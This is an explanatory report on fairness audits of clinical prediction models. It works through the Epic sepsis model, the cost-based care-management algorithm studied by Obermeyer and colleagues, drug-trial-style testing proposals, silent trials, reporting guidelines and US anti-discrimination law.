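# Mandatory fairness audits of clinical prediction models

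## Clinical prediction models and how they can fail some patients

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and past diagnoses, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will have some outcome later. Traditional models are regression equations; newer ones often use machine learning and run inside the electronic health record. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and notes that very few reach routine practice. Even so, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records in 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office.

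Some researchers and regulators want to require a fairness audit of every clinical prediction model before hospitals use it and again afterwards. A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a model's performance or effects differ between groups of patients.

### From a probability to an action

Sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals screen for it automatically. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a set limit, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running the model's second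 version in August 2025.

Since 2012, Medicare has fined hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. Hospitals use readmission scores such as the LACE index to identify patients who may need better discharge planning or closer follow-up. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) used the index's existing cut-off of 10 points to classify patients as high-risk.

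A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin can use the PREVENT equations, which estimate an adult's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, describes how the 2026 American guideline uses this estimate. Most people with a risk below 3% get lifestyle advice. A statin is reasonable after a discussion if the risk is at least 3%. The guideline recommends a statin from 5% and a high-intensity dose from 10%.

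In each case, the model flags a patient or the clinician acts when the predicted risk exceeds a decision threshold. Choosing that threshold involves a judgement about harm, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that a patient with cancer needed. They are treating the benefit of the needed operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, using a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true case, which is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%.

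Each health system also picks its own threshold for the sepsis score, which is not a true probability. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, which may explain part of the variation. An audit of the sepsis model therefore means little unless the auditor specifies the hospital and the threshold.

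### Four measures from one table

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and a model predicts each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. Staff call everyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more. The numbers below are invented, though the share of patients readmitted is close to the 11% that Wang and colleagues observed in Maryland.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Flagged? |
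|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | No |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | No |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | Yes |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 300 flagged |

Prevalence, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the false negative rate.
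- **The false positive rate** is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags: 220 of 900, or 24%.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 80 of 300, or 27%.
- **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, and one reads it row by row. Of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 40 came back, which is 20%.

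The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. If 80 of those 200 patients had come back, the model would have understated their risk by half, even though staff would still have telephoned all of them.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate group patients by what eventually happened, while PPV and calibration group them by what the model predicted, which is what a nurse knows when an alert appears. A model can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers at the 10% threshold, a sensitivity of 95%, but the women had 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities added up to.

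Studies also tend to report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on ranking, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

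### What an average hides

All of these measures are averages over everyone in the dataset, so they mostly reflect how well the model works for large groups. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 discharged patients belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority, and a tenth of each group (80 and 20 people) returns to hospital. If the model flags 72 of the 80 but only 8 of the 20, its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 90% in the majority and 40% in the minority.

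Calibration can mislead in the same way. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of 5%. Of the 160 from the majority, 4 return (2.5%), and of the 40 from the minority, 6 return (15%). In total, 10 of the 200 return, which matches the prediction. PPV could still be identical in the two groups, with 72 of 270 flagged majority patients and 8 of 30 flagged minority patients returning, so an auditor who compared only PPV would find nothing wrong.

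In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% (19 of 54) in patients under 34. With so few cases, the true rate for these younger patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the overall rate.

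The model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69, but it raised false alarms for about a third of those in this age group who never developed sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% in the youngest group. Its AUC for patients over 69 was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. Performance differed much less by race, with a sensitivity of 63% in White patients, 60% in Black patients and 59% in Asian patients. Collins and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely look for such gaps and publish the groups in which a model does badly, provided the samples are large enough to tell.

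### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, made this a public issue. It examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year.

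Outsiders can rarely examine a proprietary model, but in this study the researchers had the inputs, the scores, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict and the patients' later health, all from one large academic hospital. They followed 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and the system prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

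The test compared how sick Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a 26% difference. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients at equal scores. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets diagnosed, while laboratory values depend on this much less.

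Although the algorithm did not use race, the gap arose from its label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict and use to score its predictions. The programme was for people with great health needs, but the label was the next year's medical spending. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to getting care and lower trust in it. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost, and an auditor who checked calibration against spending would have passed the algorithm.

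This fault is usually called *label bias*. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers readmission models, uses the same cost example to prompt developers to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. They kept the method the same, left race out again, and changed only the predicted outcome.

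| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked highest. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which is a real loss if the programme is meant to save money but a small one if it is meant to treat the sick.

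The press and later papers tend to repeat a larger figure, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, one pair at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is a good measure of how far the scores were from tracking illness, but no retrained model achieved it, and 26.7% is the better guide to what changing the label alone can do.

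Having a person review a model's output is a common answer to worries about bias, but in this hospital doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

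The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and the manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Outside researchers had therefore found a fault that the company had missed, and fixing it required no new statistical method.

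Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported the finding to general readers. The researchers offered other developers free help in removing bias, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one clinical organisation calls it "a national urgency" to address disparities in health care, including those tied to race in clinical algorithms. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) still uses the risk algorithm as one of four main examples of unclear responsibility for clinical AI.

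### Who audits, and which groups

A fairness audit needs a list of patient groups, a measure to compare across them, data with known outcomes, and some idea of how large a gap is too large. Audits usually define the groups by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination.

In an internal audit, the developer or the hospital checks its own model. It has the necessary data and access, but also a reason to prefer favorable results. Independent researchers or hired specialists carry out an external audit. Obermeyer and colleagues took no money from the manufacturer and signed no confidentiality agreement, but they could do the work only because a hospital gave them access to its records. In a regulatory audit, a public authority conducts or demands the review and has legal power to act on the result. These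 categories can overlap in practice. Wong and colleagues, who call one section of their paper a fairness audit, are outsiders to Epic, but most of them work at the health systems that use the model.

The audit compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. A group defined by one attribute, such as women, is a marginal group. An intersectional group combines two or more, such as Black women over 65. Checking only marginal groups can miss a failure. For example, a model might be tested on 400 patients with sepsis, 100 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If it flags 60 of the Black women, 90 of the Black men, 90 of the White women and 60 of the White men, its sensitivity is 75% for women, men, Black patients and White patients. A marginal audit would show no gap by sex or race, even though the model misses 40 of the Black women and only 10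 of the Black men.

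## The proposal to test medical algorithms as drugs are tested

Researchers chose to audit the cost-predicting algorithm, and a hospital chose to give them the records. By contrast, a company with a new drug must first write a protocol stating whom it will test and what it will measure, then test the drug in stages on growing numbers of people. Independent reviewers at a regulator examine the results and can keep the drug off the market. If they approve it, the company and the regulator keep collecting reports of harm.

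Several groups have proposed testing clinical AI much as drugs are tested. Their proposals include staged testing and surveillance, but most leave out the regulator's power to refuse approval.

### Four phases from drug research

The proposal that most closely copies drug testing is a framework that Jacqueline You and four colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025. It covers models that hospitals buy or build themselves, including software that regulators do not class as a medical device. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) summarises the framework for readers in the drug industry.

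| Phase | In drug research | For a clinical model | Where equity comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | A small group takes the drug | The model runs on past records, or on live ones with its output hidden | The team compares the training patients with the patients the model will serve, and looks for bias in past records |
| 2. Efficacy | Hundreds take it, and researchers look for benefits and side effects | The model runs on live data in the background, and few or no staff see the output | The team compares performance and fairness across groups |
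| 3. Effectiveness | Larger trials compare it with the standard of care | Staff use the model in several settings, and the team compares it with existing care | The team checks whether it works in diverse populations and places |
| 4. Monitoring | Surveillance continues in thousands of people | The team watches for declining performance, then updates or withdraws the model | The team tracks equity along with safety |

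The comparison with drug research is loose in places. People take the drug in phase 1, whereas a model in phase 1 doesn't affect anyone's care. Phase 2 is partly preparation, in which the team decides which nurse, doctor or pharmacist will act on the output and sets the thresholds for later monitoring. Anbil and Khot's examples for phase 3 are software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient and software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Neither is a prediction model, and the outcomes measured are note quality, tone and clinician burnout rather than patient outcomes such as surviving sepsis.

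Others had divided the work into stages before You and colleagues did. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had already compared it with drug trials and pointed out differences. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists other schemes, with three to seven phases.

Anbil and Khot's proposal is advisory. It includes equity in every phase, but does not specify how large a gap between groups would stop a model from moving to the next phase, or give anyone outside the hospital the authority to stop it. Cost is also a problem. Anbil and Khot expect most of this testing to happen at large academic centres, which would then have to share what they learn with community hospitals that have different patients.

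### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, take more from safety engineering than from drug trials. They adapt a general procedure for auditing AI that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had designed, and it has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor defines what the model is for and what effect on care it should have.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor lists the ways the model could fail and ranks them, for example by how severe and how frequent each failure would be.
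3. **Collecting.** The auditor gathers data, documentation, earlier evaluations and, where possible, access to the model.
4. **Testing.** The auditor reads through individual errors, compares groups of patients, and tries to make the model fail by altering its inputs.
5. **Reflection.** The developer may retrain the model or move its threshold. The hospital may add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it.

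The main example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor reviewed the model's mistakes one at a time and repeatedly found abnormal bones and joints. The team then labelled every such case in the dataset and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. An auditor using only a list of protected attributes would not have examined that group.

Liu and colleagues treat comparisons between groups as exploratory. With many small groups, some gaps will appear by chance, so an auditor should confirm any gap in a larger sample before relying on it. They also warn against turning the risk ranking into a pass mark. This caution is sensible for a hospital trying to learn about its own model, but it is a problem for mandatory audits, because a regulator could hardly refuse a product over an unconfirmed gap.

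The closest Liu and colleagues come to a refusal is the "hard stop". The developer, the hospital and other interested parties agree a minimum level of performance beforehand, and the hospital removes the model immediately if it falls below that level. Liu and colleagues want values such as equity to inform these limits, so the parties could in principle set one for each patient group. But the parties would be setting limits for themselves. The paper leaves open who should conduct the audit and favours developers and users doing it jointly, which is far from the independent review that a drug gets. It also warns that the obvious remedy of switching a model off for the patients it serves badly may create a two-tier service in which those patients get worse care.

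### A gate at the regulator, and surveillance afterwards

American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective, but it does not require the maker to test it on a diverse population. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews devices, merely recommended such testing in 2017 guidance. In *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, two academics, Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025), propose a binding fairness check during American and European regulatory reviews and offer three designs for it.

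In the "airport" design, a device that fails the fairness check cannot proceed, just as a passenger without identification cannot reach the gate. Every company faces the same criteria, but regulators would first have to agree on them, and companies would need years of notice to plan their studies. The "fast track" design gives quicker review to devices that score well and reviews the rest at the usual speed. It adds no new requirement for approval, so an unfair device can still reach patients. In the "labelling" design, the maker publishes facts about the training data and the tests, as on a nutrition label. This design relies on clinicians to understand those facts.

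Only the airport design would keep a model out of use, and it has two gaps. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside device law (see the next section). The checkpoint also focuses on who is in the data and where the testing took place, which is not enough. Adding more Black patients to the cost-predicting algorithm's training data, for example, would not have fixed it, because the fault was in the label it was trained to predict.

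After a drug is approved, regulators collect and study its adverse effects, a practice called pharmacovigilance. In a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, Peter Embi, then president of the Regenstrief Institute, proposed an equivalent for algorithms, which he called "algorithmovigilance". The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) describes the aim as thorough testing and continuous monitoring, with inherent bias as the main worry. By 2024, Vanderbilt's medical centre had a working example. Embi's *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (2024) describes it as a monitoring dashboard combined with a governance body, a way to report adverse events and a team that responds to them.

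Adverse event reports will not reveal unfairness in a model the way they reveal a drug's side effects. A doctor may notice that a patient developed a rash after taking a new tablet. But a patient whom the sepsis model failed to flag looks like any other patient with sepsis, and nobody can tell from a single record that the model misses young patients more often than old ones. Somebody has to compute the miss rate for each group and decide beforehand what rates would trigger action. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* therefore recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment, much as a drug trial's protocol is fixed in advance. The plan would include baseline performance, alert levels, named people responsible and criteria for withdrawing the model, but it is still only a recommendation.

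### Silent trials

Both early phases of You and colleagues' framework rely on the silent trial, in which the model runs on real patients as they arrive but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. The Boston study of Epic's second sepsis model, described earlier, worked this way. Hiding the output protects patients from a bad model. It also avoids biasing the measurement, because a clinician who sees a correct warning may prevent the outcome, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

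*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that a silent trial revealed after earlier testing had missed it. At a children's hospital in Toronto, the team had built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On held-back data from the original set of 1,643 kidneys, its AUC was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 new kidneys, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

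The team suspected that the new patients were different. They were younger, and the share of obstructions on the right side had changed. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91. No test on old records would have revealed the problem, because all the old records had the same format.

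They then checked for bias by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code, and concluded that the model was safe for every group because it caught over 90% of obstructions in each. That conclusion is too strong, because only six of the obstructed kidneys in the second trial belonged to girls. The model caught all six, but a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would do that about one time in twenty. The comparison also left out race and ethnicity.

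*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats fairness checks across groups as a core requirement when an ethics board reviews a silent study. Even when boards insist on these checks, device regulators rarely if ever see what the boards reviewed, according to Shabani and Rahimzadeh.

A silent trial still measures only the model, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have believed the alert or whether acting on it would have helped anyone. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* criticizes the common practice of citing studies of very different designs as though they all supported the same claims about clinical use. Silent trials are easy to misuse in this way.

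### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

The most basic objection to comparing audits with drug trials is that an audit compares a model's accuracy across groups but doesn't measure how using the model affects patients. In a randomised trial, researchers measure that effect by giving the tool to some clinicians or patients, withholding it from others, and comparing what happens to the patients.

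Accurate algorithms often fail to benefit patients. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) points out that computer-aided detection in cancer screening finds abnormalities reliably, but so many of them are benign that it may lead to more anxiety and wasted tests. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of risk predictions with different results. In one, oncologists who received predictions of which patients were likely to die had more conversations with patients about serious illness. In the other, a system identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors prescribed no more anticoagulants than before.

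An audit can also mislead about fairness because it has no control group. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases in one group and 70% in another, while doctors working without it catch 75% and 50%. If doctors followed the model, the gap would shrink from 25 points to 10. An auditor who looked only at the model would report the 10-point gap as a fault. Hospitals could supply the comparison, but Liu and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely measure their clinicians' accuracy at most tasks.

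Some effects on equity have little to do with accuracy. *Studying harms of interventions with an equity lens in randomized trials* describes the ACCESS trial, in which automated examinations for diabetic eye disease benefited a racially and ethnically diverse group of young people by raising their screening rates.

People who want drug-style testing mostly accept this objection and conclude that models need real trials. McCradden and colleagues ask for prospective studies that measure patients' outcomes in each relevant group, since a "fair" algorithm may not lead to fair treatment. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a way to select models before paying for a randomised trial. This is a good answer in principle, but Han and colleagues write that only a few of the nearly 300 AI devices that the FDA had approved or cleared had gone through a randomised trial. Requiring one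 for every model would have held back almost all of these devices, which is a strong practical argument for settling for audits in most cases.

### A model that changes from site to site

Every patient who takes a given drug gets the same molecule, but Liu and colleagues stress that a model's output depends on small variations in each hospital's input data. The Toronto model failed because of a file format, and Epic's sepsis score needs different thresholds at different health systems. Developers also update their models, so the version that passed a test may not be the version in use a year later.

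McCradden, the philosopher Alex John London and their colleagues reply that this misdescribes drugs. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule, for the right condition, in patients whom a test has identified as likely to benefit. Outside those limits it may have no effect or kill the patient. Drug researchers look for the limits in early studies and then run a trial of the whole combination, which London and others call an "intervention ensemble". On this view a model is also part of an ensemble, and researchers should test it together with its users and setting.

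The proposal lists six things to specify and support with evidence for a clinical model: the use case, the task and the outcome it should affect, the benchmarks for success, performance across groups, the conditions of use, and a plan for monitoring. It applies the list to IDx-DR, which examines eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The system's developers had run a prospective study at ten primary care sites, with a standard camera and operators who had four hours of training. Their targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity above 75% and a false positive rate below 22.5%. The system achieved 87% and 10%, and the study found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex.

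This is very good evidence by the standards of medical AI, but the study measured only whether the system's readings agreed with those of experts. Nobody had shown that patients reached a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight, and McCradden and colleagues could find no published plan for monitoring the system.

The ensemble argument also addresses the complaint that nobody can see how a machine-learning model reaches its predictions. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* makes the same comparison.

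London and colleagues are right about drugs, but their argument makes testing a much larger job. Much of the success of Sepsis Watch, another sepsis model, came from nurses' efforts to get busy care teams to respond, and another hospital cannot copy those nurses as easily as it can copy a dose from a label. A hospital with fewer nurses and a different threshold has a different ensemble, so a trial elsewhere does not show whether the model will be effective or fair there.

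Poorer sites are likely to suffer most when a tool performs worse in practice than in testing. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a retinopathy system that had specialist-level accuracy on past images but failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. Shabani and Rahimzadeh would therefore require every AI device to pass tests in both well-resourced and poorly resourced settings. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* also proposes using routine monitoring to decide when an updated model needs a new formal evaluation, which is more realistic than running a new trial for every version. McCradden and colleagues concede that they have not yet tested whether their framework leads to better decisions.

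### Who takes part in trials

Drug trials are an imperfect model for fairness because they usually reveal little about differences between groups. To change this in the United States, the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of minority groups. It also requires researchers to design large late-stage trials so that they can check whether the treatment works differently in these groups. Since 2017, researchers have also had to submit participants' race and ethnicity to the federal trial registry along with their results. Even so, only 62.4% of studies included those data in their publications, according to *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression*.

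A trial can describe its participants in detail and still be too small to compare groups of them. *Reporting of health equity considerations in cluster and individually randomized trials* examined 200 trials chosen for their relevance to health equity, so one would expect them to do better than most. About half of those that randomised individuals, and a quarter of those that randomised clusters such as clinics, reported any results by a social characteristic such as sex, race or income. Sex was the most common characteristic, reported in this way by 19% of trials. Only one of the 200 trials had a sample size planned for comparing such groups.

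Trials of medical AI have much the same weakness, and many do not even describe their participants fully.

| | Plana and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials published | Up to October 2021 | 2018 to November 2023 |
| Number of trials | 41 | 86 |
| Median number of participants | 294 | 359 |
| Conducted at a single centre | 51% | 63% |
| Reported race or ethnicity | 11 (27%) | 22 (26%) |

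The earlier review is *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022). The number of trials had doubled by the later review, but the share reporting race or ethnicity had not improved. Of the 22 trials in the later review that reported it, 18 were from the United States. The other four, from China and South Korea, each recorded a single ethnicity. Nearly all the trials reported participants' age and sex.

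Both percentages cover only whether a trial described who took part, which is much easier than reporting results for each group. In the trials that Plana and colleagues could assess, a median of 21% of participants came from minority groups underrepresented in research. A trial of median size with that share would have about 60 such patients, or 30 in each arm, spread across several groups. These numbers are too small to detect a moderate difference in benefit.

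Clinical prediction models are also scarce in this literature. Han and colleagues excluded tools based on logistic regression, which many traditional models use. Of the 86 trials they included, only 14 used structured data such as health records, and 43% were in gastroenterology, mostly testing software that analyzes colonoscopy video.

Audits of existing records have an advantage over trials here because they can include far more patients. The median trial had 359 patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had nearly 50,000, enough to measure differences between Black and White patients that no trial of the median size would have found. It may be best to use large audits to look for gaps in accuracy and reserve trials for finding out whether a tool helps at all. Combinations of attributes are hard to study even in audits. *AI Triage in Primary Care* finds that, in studies of AI that sorts patients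 by urgency in general practice, analyses combining age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with deprivation, are almost absent.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use checklists to improve what researchers disclose, and several of these checklists now have versions for AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, so it applies to most of the evidence behind a fairness audit.

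SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require researchers to analyse the model's errors, which can expose a group that the model serves badly. Shabani and Rahimzadeh note that neither contains a formal review of fairness and suggest adding one. McCradden and colleagues are more positive and point out that trial reporting guidelines already provide for results by patient group. Both points can be true, since a trial report can give results for men and women separately without anyone judging whether the difference is acceptable.

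TRIPOD+AI is more explicit. Under this guideline, researchers should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain anything they did to make the model fairer, and report its performance in important groups.

Compliance has been poor, at least for trials. None of the 41 trials in Plana and colleagues' review met all 11 CONSORT-AI criteria, and 38 did not analyse performance errors, although many were published before the guideline. Han and colleagues' review included 63 trials published from 2021 onwards, when researchers could have known about the guideline, and 12 of them cited it.

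Even if developers complied fully with reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, someone else would still have to decide whether a model is good enough to use. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* notes that these guidelines make research more transparent but do not themselves establish that a study was sound or a tool effective. A developer could report that a model misses twice as many cases in Black women as in White men, satisfy TRIPOD+AI completely, and still sell the model.

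## What the law requires of developers and hospitals

Reporting guidelines bind only researchers who want a journal to publish their work. Laws can compel developers and hospitals, but each law that affects clinical prediction models covers only some of the people involved and some of the tools.

| Rule | Who must comply | Tools covered | Main duty | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
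| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 (US) | Hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funds | Anything that supports clinical decisions | Find tools that use protected attributes and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | Since May 2025 | The health department's Office for Civil Rights; patients can also sue |
| HTI-1 certification rule (US) | Developers of certified health records | Predictive tools they supply with the record | Disclose 31 facts about each tool and manage its risks | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 | The federal health technology office and the bodies that certify software for it |
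| Device law (US) | Makers of medical devices | Software that counts as a device | Show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Before sale | The FDA |
| AI Act (EU) | Makers, with lighter duties for hospitals | AI devices that need an outside assessor's approval | Check data for bias and document accuracy for particular groups | From August 2028 | Outside assessors before sale, national authorities afterwards |
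| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Public bodies, including NHS hospitals | Any | Consider how decisions affect equality | In force | The courts and the equality regulator |

### The American civil rights rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly every American hospital receives some through Medicare or Medicaid. In May 2024 the federal health department issued a rule that explains, in section 92.210, how the ban applies to clinical tools. The section covers automated tools, such as machine-learning models, and non-automated ones, such as paper flowcharts.

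Section 92.210 generally bans discrimination through the use of these tools. It also imposes two continuing duties, which took effect on 1 May 2025. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure a protected attribute, and to reduce the risk that using each of those tools leads to discrimination.

The hospital has these duties even when it bought the tool from someone else. A developer that receives no federal health funding does not have them, although its customers may press it for assurances.

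A hospital's obligations depend mostly on the meaning of "reasonable". When it issued the rule, the department listed factors it would consider, including the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A small hospital could probably meet the requirement by keeping an inventory of its tools, reading the vendor's documents and warning clinicians about known problems. The section does not require a hospital to calculate a model's sensitivity in any group of patients.

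The rule also bans discrimination based on any combination of protected attributes, so in principle it protects Black women over 65 as a group. But a lawsuit on those grounds would be difficult. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2026) points out that Section 1557 relies for enforcement on older laws, many of which cover a single attribute and have their own case law.

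### What the court removed

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 rule on 22 October 2025. It held that the health department had no authority to treat discrimination by gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. In June 2026 the department published a Federal Register notice that listed every vacated provision and confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so it still applies.

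A hospital must therefore still identify tools that use a patient's sex. But if a model worked badly for transgender patients, the Office for Civil Rights could no longer pursue the hospital by treating gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised in its press release to keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, as well as the sex-discrimination protections that the court left in place.

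The rule is fairly hard to repeal. According to La Cava and colleagues, Congress has missed its chance to cancel it by the quick procedure for rules issued late in a president's term, so HHS would have to repeal it through public notice and comment, which took nearly two years for the original rule. HHS can change its enforcement priorities and its reading of the rule much faster.

### Disparate impact

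American discrimination law separates two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over clinical tools to be about disparate impact. The cost-predicting algorithm is a typical case, since nobody set out to give sick Black patients lower scores.

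Federal policy has turned against such claims. An April 2025 executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Neither step changed the text of 92.210. But fairness audits mostly find unintended statistical gaps, which federal agencies now have instructions to treat as a low priority. HHS's promise of continued enforcement probably matters more for a hospital that explicitly treats patients differently by race than for one whose sepsis model misses more cases in one group.

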